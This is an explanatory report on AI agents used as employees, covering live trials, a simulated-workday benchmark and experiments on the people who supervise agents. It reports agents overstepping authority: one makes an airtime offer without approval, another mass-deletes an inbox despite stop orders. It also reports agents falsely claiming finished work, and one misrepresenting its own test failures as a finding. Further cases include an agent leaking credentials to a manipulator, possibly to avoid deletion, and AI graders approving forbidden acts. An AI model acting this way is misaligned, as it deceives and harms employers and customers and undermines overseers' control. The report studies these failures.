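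Ratliff says that coding tools improved dramatically over the winter of 2025–26, but that the AI employees did not fundamentally change and still lacked a sense of time. One likely reason is that an agent can find and correct many of its own coding errors by running the program, whereas it gets no error message when it describes imaginary progress in a telephone call.

The agents also had trouble deciding which requests deserved attention. Their email addresses were on the company's website, and hundreds of people wrote to them after the podcast began. Ratliff describes in Shell Game's *Kyle vs. the World* how the agents readily replied and set up meetings. Kyle assured a fan in Sydney that it definitely had time to reply. The replies were friendly and arguably good publicity, but a human assistant would have asked which meetings the company needed.

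### Cass and the mug shop

In May 2026, Hannah Fry, a professor at Cambridge, released a YouTube film about Cass, an AI agent she built on OpenClaw with Brendan Maginnis, a software engineer. The blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) recommended the film that month as an introduction to why agents are "both seductive and very scary". Cass received a good deal of attention in the HR press in November. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that the team gave the agent email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks.

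Cass's first tasks were errands. When Fry asked it to report a pothole in Greenwich, it sent a complaint to the right address, then wrote to Fry's member of parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. The letter was probably harmless, but Fry hadn't asked for it. Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, also wrote to officials in other people's names.

Asked to buy 50 paperclips, Cass found a bargain but couldn't get past the checks that websites use to block automated shoppers. The attempt cost more than $100 in computing. In *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, tapen's summary of the film attributes the cost to Cass sending its entire chat history to the model for every decision. Resending the history makes costs rise much faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) to the history. Over 200 steps, the model reads 1,000 × (1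 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million tokens, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $5 per million. With 100 steps, the cost would be about $25.

The team then asked Cass to start a business. Cass designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop, without instructions on how to do either. To add pressure, the team told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass sold nothing, although it sent many messages and social media posts, pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London, and emailed a newspaper's technology editor. It told the editor that it was an AI and described the deadline.

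Cass's sales target and deadline alone could explain its burst of marketing, so it may not have been trying to avoid deletion. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to run Cass many times with the same deadline, with and without the threat of deletion, but Fry's result comes from a single run with the threat. That run does show that an agent under pressure may contact outsiders whom nobody asked it to approach, which should worry an employer whatever the cause.

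The leak was more serious. The team introduced Cass to a software engineer called George in a WhatsApp group and told it not to share anything sensitive with him. George was Fry, using another phone number. After hearing a false story about a threat to its memory, Cass gave George its usernames, passwords and API keys, which are codes that give software access to other services. It then posted them on a public website. Anyone who found the page could have used the accounts until the team changed the credentials.

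Cass had received an explicit warning about George, the person who deceived it, but the warning and George's story were both only text in the same conversation. Ivy did better when an employee asked for a colleague's leave data, but that was a single, direct request. Maginnis warned against giving one agent private data, an internet connection and contact with people whose instructions it shouldn't follow. Most useful HR agents would have all three unless their permissions prevented that combination.

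### From one failure to a failure rate

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. To make that estimate, an employer would need to know at least how often people try to manipulate the agent and how often they succeed.

If an office's agent receives 1,000 messages a month and half of all serious attempts at manipulation succeed, the number of leaks depends on how common those attempts are. If one message in 10,000 is such an attempt, the office can expect one leak every 20 months. If the office publishes its agent's address and one message in 200 is an attempt, it can expect two or three leaks a month. Everything the twenty researchers found is compatible with both rates.

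Knowing that an agent has a weakness helps an employer judge the risk from attackers more than the risk of honest mistakes. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An attacker can also reuse a method that works. Ordinary employees don't search for an agent's weakest point in this way, so a stress trial is much less useful for estimating how often an agent will give them the wrong leave balance.

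Destructive actions like those in *Agents of Chaos* can also happen without an attacker. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it began to mass-delete messages in Yue's inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop. Such reports can't be used to estimate how often agents fail this way, because people rarely post about an agent that leaves their inbox intact.

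Another gap is that none of the three trials put a human assistant through the same treatment. People also give passwords to convincing strangers, so Cass may have been no more gullible than a new employee. But an employee who realised the mistake would probably not have posted the passwords on a website as well.

### What makes a good story

Fry and Ratliff both had an audience to entertain, and both designed situations likely to produce a good story. Few companies would threaten to erase an agent over a mug or make an agent chief executive. Editing then narrowed what the audience saw. Fry's film is 20 minutes long, according to AI Moment Podcast, so it could show at most about a thousandth of the two weeks. If Cass spent many hours answering routine emails correctly, a good editor would have cut them.

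Asanify had a commercial reason to emphasise Ivy's successes, whereas a journalist has some reason to prefer failures, particularly funny ones. Both journalists did report successes, however, including a working app and an online shop that Cass built without guidance. Selective reporting can still provide fairly good evidence of specific events, such as the password leak, because whether the passwords were on the website is a matter of fact. It provides much weaker evidence of how the agents usually behaved, and Ratliff's 10% is the closest figure to a frequency in either case.

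Ratliff said in the Clearer Thinking interview that nobody can tell how much of an agent's behaviour is a "stage play" without seeing its full instructions. Ratliff was talking about experiments such as Anthropic's vending machine, but the warning applies equally to HurumoAI. Kyle played a start-up founder, so the boasting may reflect how the model portrays founders more than how it would behave as a payroll clerk. The false reports of finished work are harder to explain as acting, though an agent playing a busy executive might well make up work to report.

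Press coverage was again selective. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) is almost the same article as the one about the mugs, published a day later in the New Zealand edition with the leak in the headline. The headline gives self-preservation as the reason for the leak, although Cass may have just followed a stranger's instructions. *Agents of Chaos* is easier to check for this kind of embellishment, because Shapira and colleagues published the full logs of the Discord conversations alongside the paper. A reader who doubts their account of Ash can look up what the outsider asked for, what Ash proposed and who approved it.

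## Simulated workdays: how reliable current agents are

To measure an agent's reliability, researchers need to see what it does when the same situation comes up again, which requires a simulated office that they can reset. A live trial gets only one run of each day. Colleagues remember what the agent did, customers have gone home, and the operators have often changed the instructions by the following week. When Luna recommended dismissing an employee, for example, nobody could rerun that morning with a differently worded message to see whether it would recommend the same thing.

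*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early simulated workplace, reproduced the internal websites and data of a small software company. Agents had to browse the web, write code, run programs and message simulated colleagues. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help, mostly the simpler ones. Later models have beaten that score. The simulation was also limited because the colleagues mostly served as sources of information, while real colleagues refuse requests, press for favours and have the right to decide things that the agent doesn't.

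### A hundred workdays

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) makes the simulated colleagues the difficult part of the test. It has 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing and logistics, with 482 colleagues in all. The researchers work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with tests and data made by professionals and so benefits when a new test exposes faults in current models.

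In the simulation, the agent works one job for one day without being assigned a specific task. It starts with a job title, an email address and a folder of reference material such as the company handbook. Work is either waiting in the inbox or arrives during the day by email, chat and calendar. Most of it is technically easy, like updating a schedule or answering a customer, but the agent has to work out whose approval it needs, what it may tell the customer, and when to wait for somebody else.

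A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays every colleague, and each colleague has a role, some authority and goals that may conflict with the agent's. Ordinary software gives a colleague a turn only when something the agent sends or changes reaches them, or when the day's script calls on them. Each turn by the agent takes 30 simulated seconds, however fast the model runs, so an agent that misses a deadline has planned badly or waited too long. If an agent did the same things at the same times in two runs, the scripted events would be the same, although the colleagues might word their replies differently. The software discards any run in which a scripted event did not happen as written.

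At the end of each simulated workday, the same DeepSeek model grades the agent on a fixed list of checks. The workdays have 566 checks in total, an average of between five and six each, and 162 of them test whether the agent avoided a forbidden action. The agent passes the day only if it passes every check. Barres and colleagues ran each workday three times for each of eleven models. They tested nine of the models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

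Each check cites a place in the simulated office where the agent could have learned the rule, so that agents aren't failed for breaking rules they could not have known. For every task, a correctly done reference workday had to pass all the checks, and workdays with deliberate mistakes (690 across all tasks) had to fail the checks meant to catch them. Reviewers who had not written the tasks then found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews, and a separate team rated the checks fair in 501 of 562 ratings. The researchers revised the tasks after each review.

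The automated judge did about as well as a human grader. Reviewers who had not seen its rulings agreed with 93.1% of them, and with each other on 90.4%. On whole workdays, however, the judge was too lenient. The reviewers reached a joint verdict on 150 runs. They failed eight of the 73 runs that the judge had passed (11%) and passed none that it had failed. The published pass rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

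### Airtime that was not the agent's to offer

In one workday, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show that matters to an advertiser. The agent has to rebuild the listings and keep several departments informed, including the newsroom and master control, which puts programmes on air. The advertiser will want a replacement slot, but a contract in the agent's files bars anyone from proposing one to the advertiser until the sales manager has agreed in writing.

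OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, did this workday three times at its highest reasoning effort. It passed all 12 checks in one run. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot by email before the sales manager had approved it, and the advertiser replied as if the slot were available. In one of these runs, the agent tried to withdraw the offer hours after telling the advertiser when to tune in.

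The judge failed both days despite the attempted withdrawal. This is strict but reasonable, because if the sales manager had promised the slot to someone else, the station would have to break a promise to one of them, and another email from the agent would not change that. The rest of the work was good, and on one of the failed days the agent passed the other 11 checks. A manager who looked only at the finished schedule would have found nothing wrong.

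Other models didn't object to the offer either. Barres and colleagues gave transcripts of the two failed days to five models, without the checks, and asked each model three times per transcript whether the agent had handled the day well. All 30 answers were yes, and 19 described the offer and approved of it. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule". The agent had made the same mistake. A programming director decides when shows go out, but at this station the sales manager decides what to offer this advertiser.

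Across 446 runs on 30 tasks, four of the five models again missed most failures, objecting to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had marked as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra caught 69%, but it also objected to 30% of the runs that had passed. Its detection rate on its own runs was 33 percentage points lower than the comparison with other models' runs would predict. Seymour Cash, Claudius's lenient AI chief executive, may have had the same problem.

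### Passing once and passing every time

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of the workdays on a single run. It passed 84.0% at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% all three times. The table gives the same three figures for some of the other agents, each at the highest effort tested:

| Agent | Single run | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
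| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| Devin, running on Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.0% | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) | 20.3% | 32.0% | 10.0% |

An employer gets only one attempt at each day, so the middle column overstates how reliable the agents would be at work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon look equally good in that column, but Gemini passes every attempt on far more of the workdays. The judge's leniency also inflates every agent's scores. If 11% of the runs it passed here were also wrongly passed, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-run rate would be about 61%. Barres and colleagues do not make this correction, because the runs that people reviewed came from two other models, mostly on earlier versions of the tasks.

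GPT-6.2 Astra passes some workdays reliably and almost never passes others, so its failures are concentrated in the hard ones. Of the 94 workdays with three graded runs, it passed 47 every time, failed 15 every time, and had mixed results on the other 32, where its success rate was slightly above one half. It therefore passed 84.0% of the workdays at least once and 50.0% all three times. If it had the same 68.2% chance of passing every workday on every run, those figures would be much further apart, at about 97% (1 − 0.318³) and 32% (0.682³).

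Reliability therefore depends on the job. If each day brings a new situation as hard as these, the chance of five good days in a row is 0.682⁵, or about 15%. If every day is much the same, the agent will either do well most of the time or keep failing in the same place, and the employer can find out which by trying it. Three good days are not enough to be sure, because an agent with an 80% chance of handling a certain kind of day correctly will still succeed three times in a row 51% of the time. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra is probably less reliable than its record suggests on some of the 47 workdays it always passed.

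In the last row of the table, the best single-run score rose from about 20% to 68% in less than seven months. Claude Opus 4.8, which one account names as the model behind Luna, scored 19.7%. Many of the mistakes that shopkeeping and office agents made in live trials in the first half of 2026 therefore came from models much weaker at this kind of job than those now on sale. It is harder to say which of those mistakes a newer model would have avoided, because models have not improved equally at everything.

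### Competent work and broken confidences

Barres and colleagues sorted the checks by what makes them difficult. A technical check, such as getting the figures in a report right, is one the agent can pass alone with what it has. An organisational check, such as waiting for an approval, depends on the agent's relationship to other people. On average across the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. They passed 61.3% of the organisational checks that require discretion and fairness.

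Every model, at every level of effort, did worse on the organisational checks than on the technical ones. The organisational checks also account for most of the failed days. On workdays with both kinds of check, the three strongest agents passed every technical check in 79% of the 305 runs they failed. A language model sorted the checks into the two kinds and one of the researchers corrected its work, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. The gap remained under four other ways of drawing it.

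Even a fairly small error rate per check leads to mistakes on many days. GPT-6.2 Astra passed about 92% of its checks. If its errors fell at random, it would complete an average workday of 5.66 checks without a mistake about 62% of the time (0.92^5.66). The actual share of days without a mistake was a little higher, at 68.2%, because errors tend to cluster on the same days. An office that scored the agent on individual checks would see a success rate above 90%, even though the agent made a mistake on nearly one day in three.

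The most common failure of discretion was revealing a secret while declining to discuss it. For example, if a colleague asks whether someone in accounts is leaving, an agent might reply "I can't discuss that before Friday's announcement", which follows its instructions literally but still answers the question. Such replies accounted for 20% of the failures on checks of discretion and fairness, and 29% among the three strongest agents. Agents also raised a colleague's apparent mistake in front of the team. Similar tactlessness annoyed Team Agent's human colleagues.

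Other failures resemble those in the live trials. Across all the models, agents waited past a known deadline on 573 failed checks, much as Ivy left queries for days. On 271, they gave in to pressure from someone without authority, as Claudius did over the vote for a chief executive. On 133, they reported a step as done before it was, as the staff of HurumoAI did. A language model assigned these labels from the transcripts, so the counts are rough. But the resemblance is some evidence that agents behave the same way in the simulated office as in a real one.

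### Why more reasoning helped less with restraint

Raising the reasoning effort cut failures to do something required by 30%, from 17.9 to 12.5 per 100 checks. Failures to refrain from something forbidden fell by only 10%, from 27.9 to 25.1. Reading the failed runs showed a similar pattern. At higher effort, agents left 38% less work undone, while the changes in overstepping and leaking were too small to distinguish from chance.

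This is likely because many omissions come from stopping too soon. At higher effort, agents took up to 3.8 times as many turns, which gave them more chances to notice an unanswered message. The largest fall came where the agent had signed off early or slept through a deadline. Extra turns don't help when an agent wrongly treats making an offer as within its authority. The models that graded runs without the checks seem to have made the same mistake. When they passed a run despite a failed check that human reviewers considered fair, they described the forbidden act and called it right in 39% of cases, and didn't mention it in another 47%.

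The difference between acting and refraining is less certain than the two percentages suggest. When Barres and colleagues compared the two kinds of check within the same workdays, the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Claude Opus 5.5 was also an exception, since higher effort cut its failures to refrain by 12.9 percentage points. That model evidently uses its extra reasoning in a way that helps, or it failed to refrain unusually often at low effort.

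If the agent errs because it has a mistaken belief about authority, telling it the rule at the right moment should work better than having it think longer. Claudius stopped selling so much below cost once it could see what each item had cost. Researchers could test this on the television workday by moving the rule about the sales manager from the contract to the agent's standing instructions and running the day a hundred times each way. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average of $2.28 a run, the test would cost about $460 for the agent alone.

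### General ability is a poor guide to discretion

An employer that chooses a more capable model may not get a more discreet one. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models' results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On checks unrelated to keeping confidences, the correlation between pass rate and index score was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On the 36 checks of keeping confidences, it was 0.30, too weak to distinguish from no correlation with so few models.

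Random measurement error doesn't seem to explain this, because models that kept information confidential on one half of the tasks tended to do so on the other half too. A simpler explanation is that the index contains little about discretion. By the researchers' count, fewer than a quarter of 522 prominent benchmarks are presented as testing anything organisational. A developer can therefore raise a model's mathematics and coding scores without testing whether it can keep a redundancy confidential.

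This is still weak evidence that discretion and ability are unrelated. The 36 checks come from 27 workdays, and human reviewers and the judge agreed least on these checks. The researchers had also selected the tasks using four of the 15 models, and those four had the most extreme rates of leaking. Without them and two of their successors, the difference between the correlations is no longer significant. The three strongest agents leaked less than the three weakest, failing 31.4% of these checks compared with 48.2%. Ability may well help, but an employer who needs a discreet agent would have to test for discretion directly.

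### Professionals in the same seat

None of the live trials compared the agent with a human doing the same job. Barres and colleagues made that comparison by having 54 professionals work through some of the same simulated days as the agents. Professionals working alone met 39.6% of the checks and passed 6.2% of their workdays outright. Having an AI assistant raised the share of checks that professionals met by 20.2 percentage points.

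On 27 of the workdays, the researchers could compare people and agents on exactly the same checks:

| Checks | Professionals | Average agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organisational, apart from discretion | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The professionals were at a severe disadvantage because they knew nothing about the company and their clock ran eight times as fast as real time. Someone who spent five minutes reading the advertiser's contract lost 40 simulated minutes, whereas an agent could read it in a single turn of 30 simulated seconds. The professionals explained 286 of the checks they missed, and said they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of those in their own jobs. They may have overestimated themselves, but most would probably have known whose approval they needed in an office where they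 had worked for a year.

About two-thirds of the workdays in the table (126 of 186) also involved an AI assistant, so the first column doesn't measure people working alone. The fast clock should have harmed discretion less than spreadsheet work, because saying nothing takes no time. The average agent only matched the hurried newcomers on discretion, even though it could read every file. GPT-6.2 Astra did considerably better than both, although this result rests on 20 checks.

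Mercor's comparison with accountants used tasks that involved no colleagues. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026), who also worked on the simulated workdays, gave 12 accountants four month-end exercises. Each meant finding figures in a company's files, doing the calculations and delivering a table. The accountants averaged about 37% and mostly took between 30 minutes and three hours per exercise. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes.

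Barton calls the participants junior accountants, but all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years' experience, more than most people in entry-level posts would have. Their scores were low partly because the exercises came from tasks designed to defeat AI models, and because one overlooked number could ruin the total. The designers of the exercises had expected 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The exercises were also simplified. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports a top score of 71.5% on the full benchmark of 100 tasks.

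Even so, an agent that reads files this accurately outperforms the average licensed accountant at one substantial part of the job. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, passed only 24% of the simulated workdays on all three attempts. These results are compatible because the accounting exercises, unlike a junior accountant's job, don't require waiting for a sales manager or keeping secrets.

### Freelance projects and one employer's own tasks

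The Remote Labor Index tests agents on larger pieces of work. Its 240 projects come from 23 kinds of freelance work, including animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they total more than 6,000 hours and $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. An agent's score is the share of projects it completes to the standard a client would expect of a professional.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That was nearly double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%, but a client would still have rejected about eight in ten of Claude Fable 5's projects. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

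A freelance project comes with a written brief, and the client judges the finished product. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that such tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do whole professions. For example, an agent can deliver an excellent animation without having to decide whether it may promise the client another one. The results on the simulated workdays support this argument.

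Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried agents on its own employees' regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. The highest-scoring agents in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models under test.

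Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newer ones in the title. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. But the researchers had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an employer removes tasks from its test as soon as an agent can do them, agents will keep failing the test even as they do more of the work.

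### Difficult days and patient colleagues

The simulated workdays have a similar bias. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100 after filtering for quality, variety and difficulty. Each of the 100 was a task that at least one of four models had failed, and all four had failed 46 of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's 68.2% is therefore not the share of ordinary office days it would complete. If one day in ten were as difficult as these and the agent handled all the others perfectly, it would fail on about 3% of days, or eight in a working year of 250. Nobody has measured how common such days are in real offices, and their frequency surely differs between a payroll department and a television station.

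The selection also makes some comparisons between models unfair. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek 4.1 were among the four models used to choose the tasks, so their scores may be low compared with those of models that weren't used. Testing on new workdays chosen without running any model would show whether this is the case, and would give a better estimate of the failure rate in ordinary work.

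The simulated colleagues may make the workdays easier than they should be, because language models tend to be patient and cooperative, whereas a real sales manager may answer curtly or not at all. Barres et al. had two other models play the colleagues on 30 of the workdays and found no significant change in three agents' scores. With so few tasks, they could have missed a change of several percentage points. The three models that played colleagues might also all be patient in the same way, which only a trial with human colleagues would reveal.

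Each simulated office also exists for only one day. Team Agent's colleagues learned to distrust it and took some conversations elsewhere, but the sales manager at the television station has no earlier bad experience with the programming director. The agent also has no old notes to misread. Luna wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it over several months. To reproduce that failure, a simulation would have to keep the same agent in the same office until the handbook dropped out of its working memory, then have an employee arrive late.

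## Randomised experiments on the people who supervise agents

The simulated workdays scored agents that worked alone, but most companies have a person check an agent's work. Bota's staff, for example, approve everything that Junior does. This works only if the person notices mistakes in time to correct them, and none of the live trials measured how often that happens. Two experiments published in 2026 studied supervisors and randomly assigned what each one supervised. In one, customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, supervised an agent answering real customers. In the other, HR and finance managers looked for errors in documents that they believed came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee.

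### An agent on Taobao's service desk

Alibaba developed its agent in May 2024 and tried it that August on Taobao, its main shopping site. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. One of the five authors works for Alibaba, though the results are not favourable to the agent.

The workers were remote gig workers who usually had about three chats open at once. Alibaba paid them per chat and multiplied the total by a quality bonus. It divided them at random by employee number. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised the agent while the other 345 worked without it. Nobody had the agent in the first half of the month, so Wang and colleagues could compare how workers' results changed in the two groups over the same days. A worker who is always slow, or a sale that keeps everybody busy,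 does not distort this comparison.

The agent dealt only with standardised problems, many about payments and promotions. Such problems made up less than 10% of Taobao's chats, and 5.8% of those in the experiment. The agent looked at the customer's orders and earlier messages to identify the problem, asked questions, and followed the same decision trees as the human workers. Each supervisor supervised an average of 38 of the agent's chats over the 17 days, or two or three per working day, and handled about 40 chats of their own each day.

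### How a chat reached a human

A designated worker could follow each of the agent's chats on a separate screen. A worker who is answering three other customers can't read everything, so Alibaba also ran two monitoring programs. One raised an alarm when the customer asked for something the agent couldn't do, which Wang and colleagues call a technical escalation. The other checked the customer's language for signs of frustration or doubt about who was answering, and its alarms led to emotional escalations. Workers could also use their own judgement to take over before any alarm. The agent did not return to a chat after a worker had taken over.

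In one chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The agent correctly found that the refund had gone through, but it replied that there was no issue and left the customer's question unanswered. A worker took over, found a service fee that the customer had not included in the claim, and refunded the rest.

The agent finished 35% of its chats alone. Technical alarms sent another 44% to a worker, emotional alarms sent 9%, and workers took over the remaining 12% without an alarm. Workers therefore completed nearly two-thirds of the chats that Alibaba had picked as suitable for an agent.

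### Shorter chats and lower ratings

The table gives the changes that the agent caused, compared with workers who didn't have it:

| Chats | Duration | Customers who came back within seven days about the same problem | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | −3.1% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Standardised chats, which the agent handled | −15.5% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.41 |
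| All other chats, which people handled | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.09 |

Wang and colleagues measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Their coefficient of −0.168 means the agent's chats were 15.5% shorter (1 − e^−0.168), not 16.8%.

The 0.41 fall in the average rating is large, equivalent to one in ten Taobao customers giving one star instead of five. Customers rated only 17% of chats, but that share was about the same in both groups, so a change in who left ratings is unlikely to explain the fall.

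It is less clear whether the agent solved as many of the customers' problems as a person would have. Overall, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week. The agent's effect on this figure was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about five percentage points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a significant increase of 2.5 points.

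A manager who looked only at Alibaba's overall averages would have seen faster service and no loss of quality, even though the customers who happened to get the agent had a noticeably worse experience. The agent handled few chats, and ratings rose slightly on the rest.

The experiment compares a supervised agent with a person working alone. No group of customers got the agent without a supervisor, so the figures can't show how much the supervision helped.

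### Technical failures and angry customers

To find out when intervention worked, Wang and colleagues paired each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the mood of the customer's first message, the worker's record and several other characteristics.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
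|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Technical alarm, worker took over | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional alarm, worker took over | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

When workers took over after a technical failure, customers were about as satisfied as if they'd had a person from the beginning, although their chats took a fifth longer. A technical alarm goes off when the customer has asked for something that the agent can't do. The worker usually can do it, and the customer is seldom upset yet, so the rest of the chat is much like any other.

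An angry customer still has the original problem and now also has a complaint about the service. The emotional alarm also tends to come late. Judging by the average number of exchanges and the worker's share of them, the agent had gone through roughly three exchanges before the worker arrived in chats with a technical alarm, and almost seven in chats with an emotional alarm. Some delay is unavoidable, because a program that detects frustration can't respond until the customer is frustrated. Alibaba might do better with an alarm for common causes of frustration, such as the agent asking for the same order number twice.

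Emotional escalations account for only a small part of the fall in ratings, however. Weighting each change in the table by its share of chats gives a total fall of about 0.45, close to the 0.41 from the main analysis. Emotional escalations contribute 0.08 of this. The chats that the agent finished alone contribute 0.30, or two-thirds, so better rescues would have recovered relatively little. Ivy's perfect record on escalations similarly leaves out the conversations that it did not escalate, which nobody reviewed.

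The agent solved problems in half the time but left customers less satisfied. Customers whose chats it finished were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues suspect that its manner of communicating lowered satisfaction. People who worked with Team Agent at Google also had strong feelings about its tone.

The comparisons by type of escalation are weaker evidence than the overall effects, because escalation was not randomised. Suppose 100 customers all open politely, but ten of them will get angry whoever answers, because Taobao is going to refuse their refunds. When the agent answers, the alarm puts those ten in the emotional category, and the matching compares them with customers who opened just as politely but mostly stayed calm. The angry group would give lower ratings even if the agent had done nothing wrong, so the figure of −0.93 probably exaggerates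 the harm. The chats that the agent finished exclude many of those that went badly, so their true fall in ratings may be larger than 0.86.

### Did the workers try less hard?

Wang and colleagues also found that workers put less effort into the chats they took over after an emotional alarm. They sent an average of 8.9 messages in these chats, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm. A language model labelled the transcripts for whether workers were proactive, for example by offering an explanation before the customer asked for one. It labelled them proactive in 44% of chats after an emotional alarm and 58% after a technical one. After an emotional alarm, workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but they expressed as much empathy. The model's labels are fairly trustworthy, because trained assistants who read 500 of the chats agreed with them more than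 90% of the time.

The paper attributes this to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying when effort seems useless. A worker who sees a long, bitter exchange may decide that nothing will save it. That is plausible, but the gap in effort seems too small to explain most of the gap in ratings, because sending one message fewer is unlikely to lower the rating by nearly a whole star. The influence could also run the other way, since a customer who has given up answers curtly or leaves, giving the worker less opportunity to be proactive.

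Pay may have mattered too. Wang and colleagues describe a scheme in which workers earned the same amount for a standardised chat whether they or the agent handled it, and the quality bonus seems to have applied only to other chats. So workers had little financial reason to win back a customer whom the agent had annoyed. This can't explain why they tried harder after technical alarms, since the same pay applied to those, but it could have reduced their effort in supervision generally.

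When workers stepped in unprompted, they made about as much effort as they did after technical alarms, and they also stepped in early. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters more than whether a human or an algorithm starts the takeover. But workers chose these chats themselves and may have picked the ones they could save. Stepping in early also didn't keep ratings from falling by half a star. Alibaba could separate the effect of timing from that of selection by making the frustration alarm more sensitive in a random half of chats.

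### Better service on the chats the agent did not touch

Workers with the agent got higher ratings on the chats they handled themselves, and finished them slightly faster. This result does rest on random assignment, and it is encouraging because those chats were 94% of the total. Wang and colleagues attribute it to attention. Workers with the agent switched away from each of their own chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less on other things while it was open, out of an average of 213 seconds. They had as many chats open at once as the other group.

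Six seconds is very little time, and help with two or three chats out of 40 is little relief, so a 0.09 rise in ratings from them is surprising. Part of the reason may again be the bonus. Supervisors could leave the chats that didn't affect their bonus to the agent and concentrate on those that did. If they did this, some of the improvement came from supervising the agent less closely, and a company that paid workers to watch it more closely might lose that part of the improvement.

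Wang and colleagues consider having specialists supervise the agent, since they might notice a customer's frustration sooner. But specialists would spend their days with customers the agent had already failed to help, and would slowly lose touch with ordinary service work. The experiment didn't include any specialists, so it can't show which arrangement is better.

### What has changed since August 2024

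The effect sizes are a poor guide to decisions about products on sale today, because the models available in August 2024 are at least two generations old. The best score on the simulated workdays more than tripled in 2026 alone. A current agent would almost certainly finish far more than 35% of Taobao's standardised chats, and might also write in a way customers like better.

The supervisors' abilities have not changed, and they still have other work to do. Better agents may make their task harder. If an agent finished 90% of the same chats, each worker would take over only about once every three or four working days. They would get little practice and have less reason to watch the monitoring screen. The cases that still reached them would probably be the difficult ones.

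### ALEX-3 and the planted errors

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had managers review the same documents, with the same errors planted by the researchers, and varied only the description of who had written them. The test therefore didn't depend on how good the agent is. Wiles works at Boston University and the three other researchers at a research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a firm that advises companies on AI.

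The researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance through a professional network and surveyed them. About a week later, 857 returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. HR managers reviewed five job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed five budget documents. They had 20 minutes for the whole set and could highlight passages, flag errors and add comments.

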